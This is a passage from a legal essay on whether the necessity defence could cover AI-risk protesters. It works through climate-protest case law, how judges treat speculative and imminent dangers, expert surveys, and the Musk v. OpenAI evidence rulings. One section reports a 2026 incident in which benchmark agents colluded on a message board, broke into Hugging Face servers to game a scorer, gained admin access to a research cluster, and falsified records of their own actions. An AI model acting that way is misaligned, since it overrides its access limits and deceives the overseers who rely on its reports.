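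William Quigley, a law professor at Loyola University New Orleans, represented law professors and legal education groups who supported the defendants in *Klapstein*. More than a hundred law professors joined the brief (Nosek 2019). They argued that the fossil fuel industry and its allies used their wealth to influence climate policy while activists met violence and harassment. Their argument bears on a weak point in *Schoon*, where the Ninth Circuit assumed that lawful politics is always a reasonable alternative but also noted that nobody had shown that the Tucson protesters were systematically shut out of the democratic process. Quigley's side wanted a chance to show a similar exclusion.

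Judge Connolly, who dissented in *Klapstein*, gave the fullest defense of *Schoon*'s reasoning in a climate case. The trial, he wrote, "is not about global warming." He objected that four experts would testify at length on climate science and federal inaction, and that none of it would bear on whether the defendants had damaged property. In his view, the defendants could have turned to courts, agencies and legislatures but chose crime as "their idea of a more effective resort." He also noted that Minnesota courts had refused the defense to people who blockaded abortion clinics, because a practice the law specifically allows does not count as a harm that people may commit crimes to prevent. He would have applied the same rule to a lawful pipeline.

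The comparison with abortion is difficult for advocates of letting juries decide on the defense. If sincere belief, expert witnesses and years of failed lobbying are enough to reach a jury, protesters for causes these advocates oppose can offer them too. Advocates can reply that jurors would reject a bad case, but then the result may depend on local opinion about the cause. Connolly's rule is also difficult to defend because it treats a lawful activity as harmless for this purpose even if lawmakers never considered the danger at issue, which is a real possibility with a new technology.

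Some of the practical objections look exaggerated. The Minnesota trial judge planned to keep the case manageable by limiting the number of experts and requiring focused evidence, and could still have refused a jury instruction at the end. Excluding the defense also doesn't reliably prevent nullification. Ward's first jury deadlocked without hearing his necessity evidence, and the JPMorgan jurors acquitted with no defense before them. Jurors did the same in the 2021 trial over damage to Shell's London headquarters, a verdict the London Review of Books called "outright mutiny." But these outcomes also weaken the advocates' case, because jurors who heard the necessity defense and acquitted might have done so without it.

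Appeals also skew the American record. Prosecutors generally cannot appeal an acquittal, so higher courts mostly hear from protesters who lost at trial, like Higgins and Ward. When a jury accepts the defense, the case ends without an opinion that other judges could follow.

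## How do judges decide whether the danger is real or speculative?

Few of the judges who ruled against climate protesters doubted that the planet was warming. AI protesters can't count on similar agreement about the danger, because a judge may dismiss the catastrophe itself as a speculative harm, one the court considers too uncertain or too poorly evidenced to act on.

### What "speculative" can mean

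Judges use the word for several different problems, and evidence that solves one of them may do nothing for the others.

A danger is sometimes called speculative because its probability is low or unknown. The North Dakota judge in Michael Foster's pipeline case took the strictest view, asking for harms "certain to occur." Most law is less strict. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates the likelihood of a harmful event from its severity and argues that an unlikely event can be just as worrying as a likely one if the consequences are bad enough. American courts have long reasoned this way in negligence cases. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that a barge owner must take a precaution if its burden is less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the resulting loss.

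Hand's formula, B < PL, works badly for extinction. If the loss L is eight billion lives, even a one-in-a-million probability P gives an expected loss of 8,000 lives, which would justify almost any trespass. The same arithmetic would excuse a crime committed to prevent any disaster somebody could imagine. So a judge has to ask whether there is good reason to believe the figure for P before using it in the formula.

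Another objection is that AI has never caused an extinction, so a court can't check the prediction in its usual way, against past events. Insurers, for example, can price car accidents because they have millions to count. The lack of past events doesn't show that the danger is unreal, since every kind of accident has to happen for a first time.

The last complaint is that the harm is diffuse, meaning spread over so many people, places or causes that no one person's share stands out. Such a harm can still be certain. In *Schoon*, the Ninth Circuit thought deaths in El Salvador too general to count, although the war was already killing people. Civil courts have been more flexible. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court let Massachusetts sue over the loss of its own coastline even though rising seas threaten coasts everywhere.

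Extinction is an awkward fit for this category because the harm, though shared by everyone, would be severe for each person. A protester could truthfully say that she was trying to save her own life. A judge might answer that every passer-by could say the same, and that the legislature should deal with dangers to the whole public. That answer addresses which institution should act, but it gives no reason to doubt the danger.

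### Why climate science was rarely the obstacle

Climate defendants had thermometer records and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Courts mostly accepted this evidence but, for other reasons, ruled against the people who offered it. In *Juliana v. United States* (2020), a civil suit by 21 young people, the Ninth Circuit accepted that fossil fuels were heating the planet and that federal policy had contributed. But it dismissed the case 2–1 because the majority thought judges could not provide the remedy the plaintiffs sought.

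The protest cases were similar. The New York judge accepted that the gas plant's pollution would be significant, and Judge Connolly in Minnesota objected that the climate experts were irrelevant, not that they were wrong.

A defendant who cites the danger of AI could therefore prove that it is real and still lose, as most climate defendants did. She also has more to prove, because there is no measured trend for AI catastrophe comparable to rising temperatures. Her evidence consists of incidents, tests, expert assessments, surveys and warnings from AI company leaders.

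### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best evidence that AI systems can escape their developers' control comes from a security test that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, through a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a software flaw and retrieve a string of data as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work in isolation. But METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

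The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks. Within hours they worked out how to generate the flags anyway, but they wrongly believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

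OpenAI confirmed the main facts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and called the incident a "warning shot." The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained full control of one and obtained limited private data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning, but the attack continued. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.

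In court, this evidence would count strongly against the objection that nothing like a loss of control has ever happened. Hundreds of agents got around their restrictions, cooperated and broke into another company's computers, and no human told them to. It is much weaker evidence that AI threatens mass death. The agents were trying to raise their test scores, which the attack did not do, and OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The investigation did not examine whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances.

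A defense lawyer for OpenAI could question METR's investigators about the limits of their work. They spent six days on the company's premises, an agreement limited them to seven questions, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. They reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they considered unreliable. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 in free computing credits. These limits matter for finer points, such as the motives of the agents under investigation, but they hardly affect the central facts, which OpenAI has admitted.

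### Safety tests and the international report

Tests have an advantage over forecasts as evidence because other researchers can repeat them and measure how often a behavior occurs. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack and found that probing the limits of the test environment and sending unauthorized messages to other agents both became more common as training went on. A company can reply that tests are artificial. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, OpenAI's models had never solved 198, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with solvable tasks might have behaved better. But the attack also reached servers at Hugging Face, which were not part of any test.

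The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, is the nearest equivalent to an IPCC report. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union nominated members of its advisory panel, and the experts had full discretion over the content. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, its section on loss of control covers systems that evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist being shut down. The report also cautions that experts differ widely on how likely loss of control is.

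That caution limits the report's use in court. It would help a defendant show that scientists and governments take loss of control seriously. If she offered it to prove that catastrophe is likely, the prosecutor would only have to read out the sentence about disagreement. Climate litigants, by contrast, could cite the IPCC for an agreed finding that people are warming the planet. The AI report also came out in February 2026, five months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

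### What the expert surveys measured

AI researchers disagree about how likely catastrophe is. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One question was about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given much higher figures.

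About 15% of the invited researchers took part, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to answer. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined after reading the questions, objecting that many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replied in its *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk. It also found the same 5% median among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the effects of smarter-than-human machines.

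This answers the charge of bias well, but it makes the survey harder to use in court. People who can barely remember thinking about a question are not experts on it, however much they know about machine learning. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) likewise found that many AI experts had limited exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety.

Other samples gave quite different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a similar question to the audience at a Harvard event, and the median answer fell between 40% and 60%, though people who attend a talk on existential risk are not typical. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, with a response rate that AI Impacts puts at 4%. Their results point in the opposite direction. Karanam, a member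 of the team, answered the title question of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* with "our survey suggests not."

Estimates of the danger depend even more on how the event is defined than on who is asked. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 risks over several rounds, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The study counted an event as "catastrophic" if it caused more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked about the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and separately about a much smaller disaster.

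| Survey | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities, within five years | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity, by 2030 | Median expert 0.08% if progress is slow, 1% if rapid |
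| Same panel | The same event, by 2100 | Median expert 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Same panel | AI event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median expert 62% |

A lawyer who told a jury that experts see a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030 would be quoting a real figure, but jurors who took "catastrophe" to mean the end of civilization would be badly misled. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarize what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. All the surveys in the table also predate the July break-in, which may have changed some minds.

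The surveys are most useful for showing that a defendant's fear was reasonable. To show that her belief was not eccentric, she can point out that the median researcher in a large survey put the chance of human extinction or something close to it at 5%. In California she must also prove that there was an emergency, and the researchers' guesses don't prove that there was one.

### The case that AI is an ordinary technology

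An AI company contesting the danger could draw on *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change society about as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as slowly. They argue that after a method is invented, companies must still build products with it and people must reorganize their work around those products. This takes decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which gives institutions time to adapt.

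Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capabilities from the power people give it. In the usual disaster story, a machine receives an innocent goal and takes over the world to achieve it. They reply that nobody would put a system in charge of anything important until it had proved itself in less important work, where a tendency to pursue goals in absurdly literal ways would show up. They favor ordinary controls such as audits, monitoring and limits on access, and measures to make society more resilient to failures.

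Narayanan and Kapoor's definition of "speculative" is more exact than any in the protest cases. They call a risk speculative if its true level might be zero and further research could settle whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements ruled the impact out. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because nobody doubts that it is possible. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers did not intend, the most speculative of the risks they discuss.

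The July 2026 break-in, more than a year after the essay, is evidence against part of this argument, because the agents got into Hugging Face without anyone giving them access. Competition could also lead companies to hand over power too early, and the experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave competitive dynamics the joint-highest severity score of the 24 risks. But Hugging Face cut the agents off within days and the damage was limited, which someone who believes in resilience could fairly cite as support. The incident establishes that some kind of loss of control has happened, but whether it could grow into a catastrophe is still disputed.

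### Using executives' words against their companies

Some of the most quotable evidence comes from the people who build frontier AI, though whether a jury may hear their statements depends on who is on trial. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several examples, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong."

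Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts normally exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the speaker, but they have long made an exception when the speaker is the opposing party. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2), this exception covers statements a company's employees made about matters within their job while they held it. California's exception covers people whom the company authorized to speak for it, which would normally include a chief executive. Neither rule requires the speaker to have used a sound method.

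The nonprofits that sued in November 2026 rely heavily on such statements in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*. They cite Amodei's 2025 estimate of about a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly," and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." They also cite a November 2026 securities filing in which Anthropic said the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

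These statements differ a good deal in legal value. The securities filing is the easiest to use because Anthropic made it as a company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." OpenAI didn't exist until months later, so he wasn't speaking for it. Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, before he launched his AI company xAI in 2023. The plaintiffs could still question both men about these remarks under oath.

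Even after a court admits a company's statement about a danger, the company can offer reasons to discount it. An executive may exaggerate to attract recruits, investors or attention from regulators. Lawyers who draft securities filings list remote dangers because leaving one out can lead to a lawsuit. Still, calling a danger imaginary is awkward for a company whose chief executive has put the probability at one in four.

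A protester on trial is in a worse position. Her opponent is the state, and the AI company is only the alleged victim, so the exception for an opposing party's statements doesn't apply. If she offers Altman's blog post to prove that AI is dangerous, it is hearsay. She may still be able to offer it to show that she read it and took it seriously, whether or not Altman was right. The judge would tell jurors to consider the post only as evidence of what she believed and whether that belief was reasonable. To prove the danger itself, she would need a witness whom the prosecutor could cross-examine.

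### How judges screen expert witnesses

Evidence about the danger would usually come from an expert witness, and a judge decides whether jurors may hear it. In federal court the test comes from Federal Rule of Evidence 702 and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which the Supreme Court told trial judges to check that expert testimony is relevant and reliable. The Court suggested asking whether the theory is testable, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers and whether the field accepts it. The judge examines the expert's reasoning and leaves jurors to decide whether the conclusion is right.

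California's leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small dental implant company claimed that the university had ruined a clinical trial of its product. The company's expert compared it with industry leaders and estimated its lost profits at $200 million to more than $1 billion. The California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of this testimony, holding that judges must exclude expert opinion that relies on improper material, gives reasons that the material doesn't support, or is speculative.

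A forecast of AI catastrophe does badly under both tests if the expert presents it as a precise probability. Nobody can measure its error rate, because the event has never happened. An expert would be more likely to satisfy the tests by testifying that AI agents have evaded controls, explaining how, and describing what more capable systems might do, because most of that testimony would rest on observations.

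Judges can still exclude evidence that passes these tests. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets them do so when the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value as proof, and section 352 of the California Evidence Code is similar. Evidence is unfairly prejudicial if it tends to make jurors decide for an improper reason, such as fear. Testimony that everyone in the courtroom may die could clearly have that effect.

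### *Musk v. OpenAI*

All of these rules applied in a 2026 federal case about money and corporate structure. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit and gave it $38 million in its first years. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed its charitable purpose by turning it into a profit-making business. His expert on AI safety was Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has studied AI for nearly fifty years.

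OpenAI tried to keep Russell off the stand. At a hearing in March, its lawyer said that Russell, without any scientific basis, had put the existential risk from human-level AI at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, Local News Matters reported. If the yearly risk were constant, that would be roughly 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer added that jurors might worry about themselves and their families. Musk's side answered that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk existed.

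In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, March 25, 2026), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified and allowed three of his four opinions: that AI is a transformative technology, that it presents substantial risks without further progress in understanding and controlling it, and that companies have strong incentives to pursue human-level AI despite those risks. She rejected OpenAI's argument that the third opinion was only Russell's "say-so," citing his experience and his evidence of huge private investment.

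She excluded Russell's fourth opinion, that the risks could become "potentially catastrophic" if nobody adequately addressed them. OpenAI had called it speculative, but she excluded it on narrower grounds. Russell had cited other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, and Musk's lawyers confirmed that he did not adopt them as his own. She wrote that an expert may not serve as "a conduit or transmitter" for hearsay. She also found that, to the extent the opinion relied on those unsupported figures, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value.

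The same order shows that she did not object to uncertain numbers as such. Musk's damages expert had estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. The estimate was novel and did not come from an accepted formula, but Gonzalez Rogers admitted it because the expert explained which facts he had used and how they led to his range. An AI expert who defended his own probability in the same way might therefore get further than Russell did, although the objection about frightening the jury would remain.

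Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, tried again on April 30, before the jury came in. He said the risks were scientifically accepted and that "we all could die because of AI." Gonzalez Rogers replied that Russell could testify to "the risks I've found credible," according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reported that she also said Musk was building a company in the same field despite these dangers.

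Her main reason was relevance. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she told the lawyers. The claims concerned a charitable trust, and jurors could decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises without deciding whether AI might kill everyone. She added that a federal court might one day hold a trial about the harms of AI. A protester who claims necessity could argue that her case is such a trial, since the danger is an element of her defense. But if her own judge has already ruled that defense out, the danger is as irrelevant as it was in Musk's case.

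Jurors still heard about extinction when Musk testified that AI might cure every disease but "could also kill everyone," which he gave as his reason for founding a charitable laboratory. A party can explain his motives without proving that his fears were correct. Russell testified in May about cybersecurity threats, misalignment and the race between companies, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*.

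On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Their finding was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the limit was three years and that the jury did not reach the merits. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. In an appeal, the exclusion of Russell's fourth opinion would probably not help Musk, because testimony about extinction has no bearing on when he should have sued.

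## Can a danger be imminent if nobody knows when it will arrive?

A protester who persuades a judge that AI could cause a catastrophe still has to show that the danger is imminent, or close enough in time to call for action now. No expert can say when it would happen, and how much that weakens her case depends on what the judge takes "imminent" to mean. Courts have used the word in at least three senses.

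In the ordinary sense, a harm is imminent if it is about to strike, as when a fire has reached the next room. On the "last chance" reading, the harm may be far off, but the time to prevent it is about to run out. Other judges require that the harm be certain to come unless someone acts.

Paul Robinson's treatise *Criminal Law Defenses* (1984) gives an example that separates how soon a harm will occur, how certain it is, and how soon people must act to prevent it. A ship's crew finds a slow leak soon after leaving port, and the captain refuses to turn back. The ship will stay afloat for two days, but by then it will be too far out to reach land. The harm is not about to occur, but the ship is certain to sink if the crew does nothing, and this is their last chance to turn it around. Hardly anyone would tell them to wait until the ship was going under before they mutinied. If the leak had only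 a one-in-three chance of growing, the ship would no longer be certain to sink, but this would still be the crew's last chance to turn back.

Climate defendants present much the same science in every case, so whether they satisfy the imminence element usually depends on which meaning of "imminent" the judge adopts. That choice has often decided the whole case, although several courts accepted that the danger was imminent and convicted anyway. The Ninth Circuit avoided the choice in *Schoon* by relying on the other elements, and the Washington test in *Ward* has no separate imminence requirement.

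### A tennis match in a Lausanne bank

On November 22, 2018, between 20 and 30 people pretended to play tennis in the lobby of a Credit Suisse branch in Lausanne, Switzerland, to protest the bank's fossil fuel investments. Their banner asked the tennis player Roger Federer, who appeared in the bank's advertising, whether he endorsed those investments. Police carried out those who would not leave, and prosecutors charged the activists with trespass. In January 2020, Judge Philippe Colelough acquitted them under article 17 of the Swiss Criminal Code, which covers necessity.

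The judge started from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's definition of an imminent danger as present and concrete, not past or future. He then made a last-chance argument, though he did not call it that. To avoid the worst consequences, the world had to halve its carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050, and Switzerland was nowhere near on course. According to LawInside's *L’acquittement des activistes du climat à Lausanne*, he concluded that there was no time left to wait and that the danger was therefore imminent. Sonia Seneviratne, a climate scientist, had testified that changes to society had to begin immediately. Heinemann, Ammann and Thommen, in *Discussion d’arrêts du Tribunal fédéral*, reproduce the judge's remark that political time, slow because it is democratic, was no longer compatible with the climate emergency.

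An appeal court overturned the acquittal eight months later, in September 2020. It agreed that the danger was imminent but convicted the activists because they could have protested in other ways, and it fined them up to 150 francs each, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Credit Suisse Protesters Trials*. The Federal Supreme Court upheld that result in substance in 2021 but disagreed about imminence. It interpreted an imminent danger as one that will materialize at short notice, within hours of the offense, and found that climate change did not qualify. It also held that climate change did not threaten the activists' individual interests, which article 17 exists to protect.

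LawInside's commentary, written before that ruling, argued that the Supreme Court's own precedent supported the opposite conclusion. The definition Colelough used comes from a 1990s case about a woman who had killed her violent husband. In that case, the court distinguished an attack from a danger, which is only the risk of an attack, and recognized a "lasting danger" that could turn into harm at any moment. When a danger is lasting, the harm may be much further off than self-defense allows. The commentary's example was a glacier above the village of Randa. Seventeen days after the acquittal, Swiss television reported that part of the glacier was expected to collapse soon and that residents were ready to leave at any moment.

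The glacier is a weaker example than it first appears. The people of Randa faced an imminent danger that January, but a protest in a Lausanne bank could do nothing about it. At best, the protest might slightly reduce the melting of other glaciers decades later, and that melting was not an imminent danger in the Supreme Court's sense.

Another case followed the same sequence. A protester pressed hands covered in red paint against a Credit Suisse building, and a Geneva court acquitted him on grounds of necessity in October 2020. The Federal Supreme Court quashed the acquittal in September 2021, LawInside reports.

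### The missing portraits of President Macron

French climate activists removed the official portrait of President Emmanuel Macron from town halls more than 150 times, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025). In one of the first trials, in Lyon, a man and a woman admitted taking a portrait in February 2019 and refused to give it back. Their lawyer argued necessity. The prosecutor saw no link between the theft and their cause, and asked the court to fine each of them 500 euros.

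The judge acquitted both. In the judgment of the Tribunal de Grande Instance de Lyon (2019), he described the climate danger as "grave, actuel et imminent" (serious, present and imminent) and listed the targets France had missed, including a carbon budget it had exceeded by 72 million tonnes. But he did not explain what made the danger imminent or expressly base the acquittal on necessity. He treated the removal of the portrait as a substitute for a conversation that citizens cannot have with their president, and found that the defendants had a legitimate motive for keeping the portrait. A year later, a court in Valence expressly found necessity, based on an imminent danger and a proportionate response, according to the Climate Litigation Database. Prosecutors systematically appealed these acquittals.

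France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation, ruled on two other groups of portrait-takers on September 22, 2021. In one case, six people had taken a portrait from the town hall of Jassans-Riottier, near Lyon. The appeal court had accepted that global warming could count as "a present danger or in any event an imminent peril" for humanity. It convicted them anyway because they had not shown that stealing the portrait was the only way to avert the danger, and the Cour de cassation (2021) found that reasoning sufficient.

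The Bordeaux appeal court had been less willing to discuss the science. According to the defendants' grounds of appeal, it declared that it was not for the courts to decide whether the climate danger was real or supposed. The Cour de cassation again rejected the necessity defence but quashed the convictions because the Bordeaux judges had not asked whether punishing the protest would restrict free expression disproportionately. Later litigation also addressed free expression. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that France could impose suspended fines of 200 to 500 euros on eleven portrait-takers, according to AFP's *Europe court says France allowed to fine president portrait snatchers* (2025).

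### Canada's stricter test

The Canadian law comes from two cases unrelated to protest. In *Perka v. The Queen* (1984), smugglers taking more than 30 tons of cannabis to waters off Alaska ran into bad weather and mechanical trouble, and put ashore on Vancouver Island. The Supreme Court of Canada described necessity as an excuse for conduct that is "morally involuntary." The court said the danger must be so pressing that "normal human instincts cry out for action and make a counsel of patience unreasonable."

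In *R. v. Latimer* (2001), a farmer had killed his severely disabled twelve-year-old daughter to spare her further pain. The Supreme Court of Canada restated the test for necessity as three requirements: imminent peril, no reasonable legal alternative, and harm proportionate to the harm avoided. The peril had to be "on the verge of transpiring and virtually certain to occur," not just foreseeable or likely. The girl's pain was real and would have continued, but the court did not regard it as an emergency.

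The protesters in *Trans Mountain Pipeline ULC v. Mivasair* had little hope under that test. They were charged with criminal contempt for disobeying a court order not to block the sites where Trans Mountain was expanding an oil pipeline. Their experts would have testified that the expansion would increase oil sands production, keep Canada from meeting its Paris Agreement commitments and help push warming past 2°C. Justice Affleck of the British Columbia Supreme Court rejected the necessity defense in December 2018 without hearing that evidence. Burnaby Now's *Judge dismisses claim global warming made it necessary to violate Burnaby injunction* quotes his ruling that a "clear and imminent peril," as the precedents used the phrase, "cannot be demonstrated."

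The Court of Appeal dismissed the protesters' appeals in 2020 because the protesters had lawful alternatives, so it did not need to decide whether the peril was imminent, according to the University of Victoria's *Trans Mountain Pipeline ULC v. Mivasair* (2022). Canadian Lawyer's *B.C. court’s rejection of necessity defence a blow to fighting climate change* reported that Justice DeWitt-Van Oosten did not doubt that the protesters sincerely saw an imminent peril. But the court thought their planned action looked more like a choice than involuntary conduct.

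That objection would defeat nearly everyone who relies on the last-chance reading, because a person who acts years before the harm has time to plan. The objection makes sense if necessity is an excuse for people whom danger has left no real choice, but less sense under the Model Penal Code, which treats necessity as a justification and asks whether the act was the lesser evil. Robinson's sailors could meet and vote before they mutinied, and the mutiny would still be the lesser evil.

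| Court | Was the danger imminent? | Apparent sense | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota trial court (Foster), 2017 | No | Certain unless someone acts | Convicted on most counts |
| British Columbia Supreme Court, 2018 | No | About to strike and virtually certain | Convicted |
| Lausanne trial court, 2020 | Yes | Last chance | Acquitted |
| Appeal court in the Lausanne case, 2020 | Yes | Not clear | Convicted, because of other ways to protest |
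| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 2021 | No | About to strike | Conviction upheld in substance |
| Lyon appeal court, 2020 | Yes | Not clear | Convicted, because theft was not the only means |
| Valence trial court, 2020 | Yes | Not clear | Acquitted |

### Waiting for the knock on the door

English judges came close to the last-chance reading in *R v Abdul-Hussain* (1998). Shia Muslims from Iraq had hijacked a Sudanese airliner to London's Stansted airport because they feared being deported to Iraq and tortured or executed there. The trial judge had refused to let jurors consider duress because the threat was not close enough. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions. It held that the danger had to be imminent, but that the hijackers did not have to expect the harm to come immediately. The judges wrote that if Anne Frank had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam, English law would not have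 required her to wait for the Gestapo to knock. The House of Lords was stricter in *R v Hasan* (2005), a case about threats from a criminal. It required the defendant to have expected the harm to follow immediately or almost immediately.

Battered defendants who plead self-defense raise the same difficulty. Judy Norman shot her husband while he slept, after years of beatings and threats to kill her. In *State v. Norman* (1989), the North Carolina Supreme Court denied her a self-defense instruction because a sleeping man posed no imminent threat. Critics of the ruling answer that she could not have defended herself once he was awake, so she could act only when the threat did not legally count as imminent. The Supreme Court of Canada was more sympathetic the next year in *R. v. Lavallee*. Angelique Lavallee had shot her abusive partner in the back of the head as he left the room, after he threatened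 that he would kill her once their guests had gone. Quoting an American decision, the court said that making such a woman wait until an assault was under way would condemn her to "murder by installment." It restored her acquittal and approved expert testimony about the effects of abuse.

Climate defendants can make a version of this argument about emissions. Much of the carbon dioxide from a power plant stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so a flood that ruins a coastal town in 2070 will depend partly on fuel burned today. When that flood is about to happen, it will be too late to remove the carbon. LawInside calls this a catch-22, since a court will tell defendants who act early that the danger isn't imminent, but by the time it is imminent they can no longer avert it.

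### What would be left of the limit?

The usual reply is that everyone with a cause believes time is running out. The North Carolina court feared that a looser rule would excuse killings based on a defendant's "subjective speculation as to the probability of future felonious assaults." Norman and Lavallee could at least each point to a particular man who had beaten her and threatened to kill her, while a protester who fears a policy has no such person to point to.

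The last chance to act is also hard to identify. The sailors can work out when the ship will be too far from land, but climate change has no such moment because every additional tonne of emissions adds a little warming. A protester could call any day the last chance to prevent that day's emissions. The Lausanne protest took place more than eleven years before the 2030 deadline on which the judge relied, and if that counts as a last chance, almost any time would.

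Imminence also determines when a private person may act because officials have no time to. In 2002 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered the case of Greenpeace activists who had blocked a nuclear power plant. It held that they could not break the law merely because political and legal routes seemed exhausted, but that there might be an exception if something of great value was under immediate threat and the authorities could not protect it in time.

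That exception suggests a limit on the last-chance reading. A defendant would have to identify the event after which prevention becomes impossible and show that no official could act before it. The sailors would meet this test, but the climate protesters probably would not, since a parliament can act within eleven years even if it seems unlikely to. So the claim that this reading removes every limit goes too far, and the defendant would still need to prove a causal link. But a judge could no longer dismiss a case based only on how far off the harm is, and would have to hear evidence about when the chance to act will end.

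### When would an AI catastrophe be imminent?

If imminence means that the harm is about to happen, a protester outside an AI company almost certainly can't prove it, but an employee might be able to. Suppose someone at OpenAI had noticed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face while the agents were still carrying it out, and had broken into a locked server room to cut the power. She would have been acting against a specific harm in progress, with minutes to stop it.

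The protester outside has only forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute panel's higher estimate is a 1% chance of mass death by 2030. Spread evenly over roughly four years, that is about a one in 150,000 chance on any given day.

The Swiss idea of a lasting danger might cover a catastrophe of unknown date, which could in principle come at any time, but a protester would have to show that some existing AI system could cause mass death. An unexploded bomb in a cellar is an emergency even if it has lain there for eighty years, because it already exists and could go off. Much of the worry about frontier AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

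Certainty is even harder to prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But most others in their field are much less sure, and a prosecutor could cite the median estimate of 5% in the survey by Grace and colleagues.

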